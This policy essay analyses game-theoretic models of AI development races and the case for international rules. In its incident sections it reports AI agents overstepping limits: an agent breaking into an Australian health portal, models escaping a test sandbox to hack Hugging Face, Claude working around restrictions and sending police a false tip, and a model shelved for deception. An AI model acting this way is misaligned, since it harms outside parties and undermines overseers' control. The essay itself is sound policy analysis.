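Suppose capability and safety both range from 0 to 1, and two teams consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If nobody knows how capable any team is, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If losing is only half as bad as a disaster, two teams take every precaution and the risk disappears. In the original two-team case, if both teams know how capable each of them is, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that are close in capability reduce safety to get ahead.

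*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can wait and learn how to make a technology safer before they deploy it. A state that is behind waits if the rivalry is moderate or if it is too far back to win. If the rivalry is intense and the gap is small, it risks deploying early. Making a technology safer can also backfire, because a state may then deploy a version it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

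In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once. No team can tell another that it will speed up if the other does, so the model leaves out an important reason for restraint.

### Racing ahead of safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the players respond to each other at every moment. They wrote the paper in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to pace the frontier. The players are two firms, and the model has four parts:

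- **Capability.** Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
- **Safety.** A safety threshold, which stands for what researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms cannot change *g*.
- **Disaster.** There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The risk may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues during a pause until safety catches up.
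- **Profit.** A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

Pacing means moving along the threshold at speed *g*. If two firms pace together, their profits grow at *g*(α − β), so each firm's future profits are worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times its current annual profit. If they race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but they may lose everything. If the risk above the threshold is a constant λ, the multiple for racing is 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ).

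This example uses the invented values α = 0.10, β = 0.06, *r* = 0.06 and *g* = 0.5, with time in years. Starting from the threshold, pacing is worth 1/(0.06 − 0.02), or 25 years of current profit. Racing is worth 1/(0.02 + λ).

| Annual risk λ | Both pace | Both race | Equilibrium if progress is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 33.3 | only racing |
| 0.02 | 25 | 25 | racing or pacing |
| 0.03 | 25 | 20 | racing or pacing |
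| 0.05 | 25 | 14.3 | racing or pacing |
| 0.06 | 25 | 12.5 | only pacing |

The two middle columns compare joint outcomes, but each firm chooses only for itself. Pacing can be better for the pair while one firm still gains by breaking away, so it is not necessarily an equilibrium. That depends on how much a firm gives up by slowing down, which in turn depends on its rival.

A firm that slows from full speed to half speed gives up growth of 0.05 a year, which is half of α. If its rival slows as well, the firm gets 0.03 back, because the rival's progress hurts it less. The net cost is then only 0.02. This gives the three regions of the model:

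- Below a risk of 0.02, or (1 − *g*)(α − β) in general, the danger is not worth avoiding even if both firms slow down. Only racing is an equilibrium.
- Between 0.02 and 0.05, slowing down pays if the rival does it too, and not otherwise. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 0.05, or (1 − *g*)α, a firm in the lead would slow down even if its rival kept racing. A plan to race in all circumstances is no longer an equilibrium, and pacing is.

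In this example, pacing becomes an equilibrium at exactly the level of risk where joint pacing and joint racing have equal payoffs, because each firm sees immediately if the other breaks away and races in response. The firm that broke away gets no lead, only the joint racing payoff. If progress is hidden, pacing becomes an equilibrium at a different level of risk from the one where the payoffs are equal.

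The middle region is a stag hunt played over time. At a risk of 0.03, both firms would rather have 25 than 20, but neither can get 25 by slowing down alone. Some heads of AI companies describe their position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, “I think so.” Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

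Pacing also has to start early enough. If both firms are already above the threshold and the risk is 0.03, they would have to pause until safety catches up, earning flat profits while the danger continues. With the values above, both firms prefer to pause if the wait is shorter than about five years and to keep racing if it is longer. A pause that would have served the firms' interests at one point may no longer do so a few years later, solely because they are further from safety.

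Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less speed. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the two cutoffs from 0.02 and 0.05 to 0.008 and 0.02. But research that only reduces the danger of exceeding the threshold can have the effect Stafford and his co-authors warned of. If it halved the risk from 0.03 to 0.015, firms that had been pacing in complete safety would start to race and face a 1.5% chance of disaster each year.

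### Hidden progress

Companies use their newest models internally before anyone outside sees them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay, during which a firm's new capability is invisible to its rival and brings neither profit nor risk. The assumption of no risk is optimistic, since a system can also do damage inside the company that built it. In the model with this delay, a firm that secretly abandons pacing builds up a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead in the race that follows.

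With the invented values and a risk of 0.03, breaking away is worth 50 − 30*e*^(−0.02*L*), where *L* is the delay in years. With no delay this is 20, less than the 25 from pacing, but breaking away becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about nine years. That threshold is only about four years at a risk of 0.025, and 23 years at 0.04. At a risk of 0.05 or more, pacing is better whatever the delay.

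Nine years is much longer than anyone could hide a model, but the time scale is invented, like the other numbers. If all the yearly rates, including the risk, were ten times as high, the limit would be eleven months. Hidden progress also makes joint racing a possible outcome at every level of risk, though Fudenberg and Koh use a weaker test of equilibrium here than in the visible case. They suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, to follow models before release.

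Fudenberg and Koh's previous paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), was less hopeful. It assumed that a firm that stops can never restart, and that its rival learns of the stop only after a random delay. If detection is slow, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. Each firm also thinks its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, and if trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops first. An early stop becomes an equilibrium again only if detection is faster still.

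These results seem to contradict Armstrong's finding that information raises the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, explain part of the difference. They model two states in a similar race but add luck, so that the more capable state does not always win. In their model, the risk is lower when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. States that discover they are far apart in capability compete less. Their historical example is the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly because it feared a German one. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

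The models also differ in what competitors learn about each other. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are, which can alarm them, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival has kept to its pace, so they can respond if it has not. Kreps's case for a fast, open race relies on information about strength, and it looks weaker if the United States and China would learn that they are nearly level in a race that a small lead decides. An agreement to slow down needs information about conduct, and getting that information sooner and more accurately mostly helps.

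### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model firms that maximise profit, and they say only that their results “might also apply” to competition between the United States and China. In some ways states should find pacing easier, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit, whereas a government would presumably also count the deaths of its citizens. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would also pace more readily if they took such losses into account.

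States may care more about their rival's progress than firms do. Surprisingly, this makes pacing easier in the model. It makes a lead more attractive, but it also means that a race neither side wins leaves both barely better off. If β rises from 0.06 to 0.09, the risk at which pacing becomes an equilibrium falls from 0.02 to 0.005. In Armstrong's model, more enmity always means more danger because the teams cannot respond to each other, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can stop a cheating firm from gaining a lead.

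If states are hostile enough, self-interest no longer leads them to restraint. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that states value relative capability above safety, because a rival could dominate them soon while misaligned AI is a later danger. This assumption leads directly to a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides cut safety work to the minimum.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the United States and China. In its results, which resemble Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, both countries are better off if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is exposed, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium. An agreement lasts only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. In one calculation, a follower six months behind catches up in 12 months. If it has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring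 it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. China's shortage of chips therefore gives the United States more time to notice cheating. Selling China enough chips to close the gap would make a later agreement harder to police.

### When the size of the disaster makes no difference

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In the model, two states are close to deploying AGI. The first to deploy gets the whole prize if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both states suffer the same disaster.

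Suppose a system has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it costs 8, the prize is worth *V* and a disaster does each state *D* in harm. The leader can expect 0.8*V* − 0.2*D* − 8, and the follower −0.2*D*. The disaster term is the same for both, so leading is better whenever the prize is worth more than 10, however terrible the disaster would be.

Deployment is worth its risk only if 0.8*V* exceeds 0.2*D* + 8. With a disaster cost of 100, the prize must be worth more than 35. For any prize between 10 and 35, each state would rush to deploy a system that it expects to do more harm than good, to avoid coming second. Tan calls this range the “suicide region”. If the disaster costs 1,000, the range runs from 10 to 260. A worse disaster therefore widens the range in which states race despite expecting a net loss, but the lower limit stays at 10. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, a “warning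 shot”, would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs.

Greater danger does speed up the race if each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose a state believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. With a disaster cost of 100, it will deploy if the prize is worth at least 3.75. With a cost of 1,000, it will deploy even if the prize is worth nothing, to stop the rival from going first. When rival governments each say the world would be safer if they won the race, both may mean it.

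Tan's comparison leaves out the possibility that both states wait. Suppose the prize is worth 20 and the disaster costs 100. The leader then expects −12 and the follower −20, but both get 0 if neither deploys. A state that expects its rival to wait should therefore wait too. Suppose also that if both rush, each is equally likely to be the leader. Waiting is then the better choice once a state is at least 25% confident that its rival will wait. A worse disaster makes restraint easier, because a state needs less confidence in its rival. If the disaster costs 1,000, about 2% is enough.

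Tan replies that the race has already begun, so a state must take its rival's acceleration as given. If so, confidence is zero and, as he says, the disaster cancels out. His model fits the last days before an irreversible deployment, when neither side believes the other will hold back. It applies less well to the years before, when states can still watch each other and respond.

He does think monitoring would help for a while, because a leader that can confirm its rival is years from deployment has no reason to rush. But as the rival gets close, the same monitoring may set off a final rush. His remedy is to share the prize. If the follower is sure of a quarter of it, the value at which states rush doubles from 10 to 20, and if they split it equally, there is no reason to rush. He also proposes requiring a developer to post a large deposit, which it forfeits if it deploys without a safety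 certificate. No authority could demand such a deposit from the United States or China, so sharing the prize is the more relevant remedy between states.

More competitors can have a similar effect. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value. Below that level, firms can expect to gain from it.

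### What a leader and a laggard would each need to believe

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad losing control of a superintelligence would have to be for a state to prefer holding back. Each state chooses once between racing, which carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, and pausing, which carries none. A state that pauses still develops AI, but more slowly and with full precautions, so it can still win.

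The thresholds below come from applying their formulas to a winner-take-all race whose outcome depends fairly closely on capability. Each threshold is the harm from losing control divided by the benefit of winning safely. In this example, the leader's advantage is slightly larger than the boost a trailing competitor gets from dropping its precautions.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
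|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal rivals | above 1.6 | above 8.9 |
| Leader | at any cost | above 1.4 |
| Laggard | above 3.6 | above 16.4 |

Equal rivals race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, they may both race or both pause, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 8.9 times, both pause regardless of what they expect.

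With a clear leader, the outcome depends less on trust and more on the laggard's fears. If the cost is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. Above 3.6 both pause, and the laggard does not have to trust the leader, which would pause anyway. If the United States is far enough ahead, this model suggests that China's government would be the hardest to persuade to pause. American advocates of racing usually worry instead that the leader would lose its lead by showing restraint. In the model, that can happen only if the laggard is not frightened enough to pause.

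A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier. If losing safely is worth 30% as much as winning, or if luck counts for twice as much, the first threshold for equal rivals falls from 1.6 to about 0.8.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people in a laboratory race also react to being behind. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The opponent's behaviour, early habits and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so risk preference alone could not explain them. Because each player's risk affected only that player, the experiment does not test whether people hold back when a disaster would also hit their opponent.

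### Why the models disagree

The models of Tan and of Roussel and colleagues both include a race that one side wins outright and a disaster that hits everyone. The size of the disaster is the most important variable for Roussel and colleagues because states in their model can make the disaster less likely by being careful. It is irrelevant in Tan's model, where the chance of a safe system is the same whoever deploys it, so a state that holds back only lets its rival win.

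In every model, restraint is more likely if the loser keeps a good share of the prize. Tan's states then stop rushing, Armstrong's teams take more care, and Roussel's thresholds fall. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive lead are therefore also reasons to expect restraint.

Restraint also depends on which moves a player can reverse. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down can speed up again, so it risks little by trying and can punish a rival that cheats. In *Racing to Ruin*, a stop is permanent, so a firm that stops too early cannot recover. In Tan's model, by contrast, states cannot reverse deployment. Restraint is easiest to sustain when a player can end a pause quickly and still has time to respond if a rival breaks away. Rivals probably have some time to respond at present, because the best American and Chinese AI models are only months apart.

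### The missing numbers

None of these models can determine how large the risk is, and there is no agreed estimate. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys, including evidence that 38% to 51% of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as a permanent loss of human control. They also mention median estimates of around 5% for human extinction. Using 5% instead of 15% in their formula raises the cost at which equal rivals could pause together from 1.6 to 2.9. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post by a philosophy teacher, has sliders for readers to enter their own probability of doom.

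The models also cannot show what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit and the safety institutes that followed. This evidence shows that researchers and the public are worried and that some governments were willing to set up institutions, but not how likely Trump or Xi would consider a loss of control. Tan notes that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe. His model predicts this, but leaders who did not believe the experts would also have sped up.

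Leaders can also disagree about the risk, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. In the worked example, if Washington puts the annual risk of racing at 3% and Beijing puts it at 1%, Beijing expects 33.3 from racing and 25 from pacing, so it races whatever Washington does. Washington would have kept to an agreement, but 3% is below the 5% at which it would slow down alone, so it races too.

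## What the lack of shared rules costs

The race models represent a disaster as a single number chosen by the modeller. The harms AI systems have done to outsiders so far are smaller, more varied and mostly unintended. These harms are a first test of step 3 of the argument for cooperation, that some harms would reach every state and no state can prevent them alone.

An unintended consequence is a result that the person or organisation behind an action did not aim for. Four kinds matter between states:

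- An accident crosses a border when an AI system does damage abroad that its developer did not want.
- A third party misuses a system when, for example, a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The criminal means to do harm, but the developer does not.
- Inadvertent escalation means that a conflict grows more violent although no side decided that it should.
- Competition cuts safety work short when a developer skips a test because a rival may release first. This does no harm by itself, but it makes accidents, misuse and escalation more likely.

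### Who pays for an accident

Economists call a harm an externality if it falls on someone other than the one who causes it. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, described a very small example. An AI assistant had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the gym allowed, and had harmed another customer by removing them from a waiting list. The customer, the gym and the user were presumably all in Australia, so one government could weigh the interests of all three. If the people harmed live abroad, the government that regulates the developer has much less reason to count their losses.

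Suppose two equal countries each have AI companies whose accidents cause an expected loss of 16 a year, half at home and half in the other country. A precaution that prevents one country's accidents costs that country 10. A government that counts only its own people's losses does not require the precaution, because it costs 10 and saves them only 8. If both governments require it, each country pays 10 and avoids 16, for a gain of 6. But this is another prisoner's dilemma, because each country would gain 8 if only the other took the precaution.

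If the accidents cause a larger loss of 160, each country's half is 80, and each government will require a precaution costing 10 for its own sake. An externality alone is therefore a better argument for shared rules on moderate harms than on catastrophic ones. It applies to catastrophes only if precautions are also very expensive, and rivalry can make them so. If the precaution also makes a country lose its lead over a rival, and the government values that lead at 90, the total cost is 100. That exceeds the country's share of the loss, so the government hesitates again.

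### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs a website with statistics about it. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, broke into that website. It was an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and it had already tried and failed to get unpublished data from another Australian health agency. It retrieved public and non-public files from Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed.

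| Part of the delay | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had a record but had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had OpenAI's email, but the Prime Minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It then wrote to Services Australia's address for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw the message a day and a half later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident in New York on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken “way too long” (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

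Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no patient's data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also said that the system itself had not been compromised. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's email, in which the company admitted that the agent had read internal program files and settings and created a test file on the server. It was not the only such case. OpenAI later named four Australian agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (2026).

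A reporting rule would have removed only part of the 92-day delay. From 2027, New York and Illinois will give developers 72 hours to report serious incidents. If a similar limit had covered Australia, OpenAI's warning would have arrived by 15 August instead of 10 September, 26 days sooner. That would still have been eight weeks after the breach, because OpenAI could not report it before noticing it. The Australian government accounted for the last nine days of the delay. An agreed contact for urgent warnings, like the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing are planning, might have saved most of those days.

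Australia could write an incident-reporting rule by itself, at least for companies that do business there. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. The government accepted all 18 recommendations in November, but that did not create a duty to report or set a start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. The government is also considering making “failure to prevent” such incidents a criminal offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

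Australian law can punish a foreign company after a break-in, but preventing this one would have been harder, because Australian inspectors cannot readily check how OpenAI isolates and monitors agents on its own machines. The US government could have required better monitoring, but had little reason to do so to protect Australian health statistics. The review seems to recognise this problem. It recommends international cooperation on standards, and also that Australia encourage frontier companies to do research and training there to maximise its leverage over them.

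An international rule on monitoring might have prevented the Medicare breach. China was not involved, so rivals would not have had to agree on the rule. An agreement between Australia and the United States, which are allies, would have been enough.

### Hugging Face and other break-ins

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. The models escaped the test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

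According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI did not notice the hacking for about a week. By then the threat had been contained and the FBI had been told. The Australian Signals Directorate published a notice about the incident on 24 July. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government server five weeks before that notice, but the Australian government did not learn of the intrusion until seven weeks after it was published.

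Both companies in the Hugging Face case are American, so the United States could have dealt with it without a foreign partner, but its laws were not ready. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such break-outs. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is difficult if an AI system acted by itself. California requires companies to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it defines these incidents so narrowly that no break-out has clearly qualified. New York and Illinois have copied the definition. California still sued OpenAI over the attack in November, alleging inadequate safeguards.

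The European Union came closest to having a rule that applied. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and OpenAI did report this one. The office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office is also investigating Anthropic, although lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these cases. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Hugging Face attack qualifies, since it caused no death, injury, breakdown of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks OpenAI did have to report it, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. A treaty that borrowed any of these definitions would have the same gap.

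The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* reports that Anthropic found its own models had compromised three other organisations in July. On 9 October the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes a broader set of cases in which its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Usually Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which their system marked as spam. The police learned of this two months later and called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

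The Philadelphia case didn't need a treaty either, because the company and the police were in the same country and Anthropic removed the immediate cause by changing its own practice. Google was slower to explain itself. Fischer and Presta recount that its Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

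The German Marshall Fund lists Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, among those that acted outside the intended limits of a safety evaluation. This case has the most bearing on American and Chinese cooperation, but the least public detail. Both countries therefore have developers whose models can act outside the limits of a test. If a Chinese model broke into an American hospital's network from a laboratory in Beijing, American officials could not order the laboratory to shut it down or hand over its records. They would need help from the Chinese government, and China would need American help in the reverse case.

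None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. The incidents show that models can reach strangers' computers without instructions to do so, but not how likely a model is to do serious harm there. A model that copies health statistics has not demonstrated that it could, or would, shut down a hospital. The number of known cases is also an unreliable guide to how often such incidents happen. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, so the rate may be tiny, but companies choose much of what they look for and publish. In addition, many of the models were running without their normal safeguards.

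The incidents have not frightened governments into agreement either. The German Marshall Fund notes that after a summer of them, President Trump rejected calls to slow development and wrote “WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!” Tan's model predicts roughly this response to a warning shot that leaves the payoffs unchanged. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of a Swiss security institute, argues that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring the United States and China together. If that is right, the small accidents so far have not created that shared perception.

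### Estimates of larger losses

No such catastrophe has happened yet, so estimates of large losses rely on scenarios or extrapolation. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated how much economic output the world would lose over five years after a hypothetical cyberattack on a major payments system. Across three levels of severity, the losses ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. The weighted average was $3.5 trillion, including $1.1 trillion for the United States and $470 billion for China.

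These figures give a rough measure of the externality. The United States would bear 31% of the loss and China 13%, leaving more than half to other countries. A US government that counted only American losses would accept a precaution costing up to 31% of the total expected loss it prevented. If the two countries agreed to count both their losses, they would accept a cost of up to 45%, but would still undervalue the safety of other states.

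The split of losses also matters for relative gains. Preventing the attack would save the United States more than twice as much as it would save China. With *k* again as the weight on a rival's gain, China values prevention at 470 − 1,100*k* billion dollars. This is negative once *k* exceeds 0.43, so a sufficiently hostile Chinese government would refuse to help even if helping were free. The United States would want the deal at any *k* below about 2.3. Losses from an attack on payments may be unusually lopsided, and the damage from a pandemic could be divided differently.

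The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of April 2024 instead used companies' recorded losses from cyber incidents to estimate the size of an extreme loss. Its estimate was $2.5 billion, more than four times the figure for 2017. The Lloyd's average is over a thousand times larger, mainly because Lloyd's counted disruption across the world economy, while the IMF counted an incident's direct cost to a company.

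Neither figure is an estimate of what the lack of shared AI rules costs, which also depends on how much AI raises the chance of such an attack and how much of that increase a rule would remove. If AI added one percentage point to the annual chance of the $3.5 trillion Lloyd's scenario, and a shared rule removed half of that, the rule would be worth $17.5 billion a year before its own costs. Both of those inputs are invented, and changing either by a factor of ten changes the answer by as much. The total cost is unknown because the real values of both inputs are unknown.

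### Two races and two historical parallels

The historian Niall Ferguson, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the dangers are clear enough without such a figure. His working paper of 2 June, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), describes two almost unregulated races, one among about five American companies and one between the United States and China. The possible unintended consequences he lists include mass unemployment, a financial crash, home-made biological weapons, an attack on the American payments system and war over Taiwan.

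Only some of these risks need shared rules. A government can support its own unemployed workers without China's agreement. Ferguson's evidence on jobs is also mixed. He cites a Citrini Research scenario, written as if from the future, in which AI pushes US unemployment to 10.2% by June 2028, but he also gives economists' reasons to expect new jobs. He bases his warning of a crash on a calculation. If companies invest $9 trillion in five years and investors want a 10% return, the industry needs $900 billion in annual profit, which he assumes would require $2.7 trillion in revenue. An AI treaty would not make data centres profitable, but financial regulators have reason to worry about a crash.

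War over Taiwan is the consequence that depends most directly on rivalry between the United States and China. The United States openly seeks dominance in AI and may soon have very powerful cyberweapons. Ferguson thinks China could reasonably fear an American attack and act first, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports as a step towards controlling TSMC. Neither country would have wanted that crisis when it began investing in AI. Ferguson wants American companies to make a binding agreement with each other to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and he wants the two governments to negotiate AI arms control.

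To support this, he draws on events from around 1960, comparing the AI companies to the five mafia families that fought over the narcotics trade and the two governments to the nuclear powers before the Cuban missile crisis.

Ferguson's mafia comparison works against his proposal. He admits one difference, that Washington banned narcotics but has encouraged AI. He also argues that a regulator could no more restrain the AI companies than the FBI could restrain the mafia in the 1950s and 1960s. But ten days after the date on his paper, one letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models. And by his own account, the mafia wars lasted until trials in the 1980s broke up the “Commission”, the families' own body for settling disputes, so prosecutors ended the violence partly by destroying an agreement among competitors.

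The nuclear comparison is better but has a problem with timing. Ferguson likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since America's monopoly lasted four years, while he cites Anthropic's own estimate that others would match its Mythos model within six to 18 months. More awkwardly, he notes that the Soviet Union was unwilling to discuss limits until its strategic forces had caught up. He expects China to negotiate now because it is behind and vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Roussel and colleagues' model, in which the side that is behind is harder to persuade, fits that history better than Ferguson's expectation.

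His parallels support the weaker claim that rivals can come close to disaster before they agree to any limits. What China would accept today depends greatly on whether rivals then agree because they are frightened or because they have become equal. The Cold War cannot show which reason led to agreement, because the Soviet Union went through the crisis and later reached parity.

### What guardrails cost

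Ferguson also makes a good argument against excessive regulation. Nuclear power fell from 15.5% of the world's electricity in 1996 to 8.6% in 2022. He blames this partly on political overreaction to a few accidents, whose effects on health and the environment he considers negligible compared with those of burning fossil fuels. Overreaction cannot explain the whole decline, since nuclear output kept growing until 2006 and its share fell in those years because other sources grew faster. Still, excessive caution has externalities too, because the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels burned in place of nuclear power crosses borders.

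In the example with two equal countries, a shared rule was worth having because the precaution cost 10 and prevented a loss of 16. If the precaution actually cost 20, an agreement to require it would leave each country worse off by 4. Shared rules also make such mistakes harder to notice. When one country bans something useful, its citizens can see what other countries gain from it, but they can't make that comparison if the ban covers every leading developer.

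Delay can make people less safe as well as poorer. OpenAI describes the present as a brief period in which AI helps defenders repair software before attackers have equally good tools. Under a rule that kept strong models from everyone, defenders would lose that head start. OpenAI sells such models and has an obvious interest in this argument, but hospitals and banks do need to find the flaws in their software before criminals do.

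Guardrails can also protect the companies that are already ahead. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected organisations so they could secure their software, Ferguson asked whether this was the start of self-regulation or of a cartel that would stifle innovation. The same question applies to his own plan. If the leading companies all agreed to stop releasing better models to the public, they could still use them internally and sell them to chosen customers, while a newcomer would have no public market in which to challenge them.

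Companies do sometimes hold back without a treaty. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up a release while its competitors were free to continue, which the simplest version of the prisoner's dilemma does not predict.

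The circumstances make it less clear how far such restraint would go. News of the decision came on 28 September, the same day OpenAI apologised to Australia in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), so the company had unusually strong reasons to look careful. The next day, Reuters reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies had signed a White House accord promising four layers of controls and audits, which suggests they also expected pressure from Washington. The pause was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

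A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI itself would have suffered much of the harm from releasing it. Commercial interest protects less against a model that serves its customers well but harms someone else. The agent that entered the Medicare portal, for example, was trying to finish its research on medical spending.

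## How to choose which domains need shared rules

Most of the break-ins of 2026 called for better national law or an agreement between allies, and rivals had little to do with them. A government deciding what to raise with a rival needs a way to tell such cases from the ones where only a shared rule would help. The argument for cooperation provides a test if one asks five questions about a single domain at a time:

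1. Would the harm hit all parties, whatever each did to protect itself?
2. Would the rule cost each side little of its advantage over the other?
3. Could the two sides work on it without giving away secrets or capabilities?
4. Could each see whether the other complied, or would each want to comply anyway?
5. Could the few states with leverage make the rule work?

The argument for shared rules requires a harm that both sides suffer (step 3). Without one, one side is asking the other for a favour. A government that uses AI to spy on its own citizens may wrong them badly, but other governments lose little, so a ban on mass surveillance has to rest on human rights rather than mutual protection. The harm must also remain after each state has done what it can alone, and because states care about relative gains, the two sides' losses must be similar in size.

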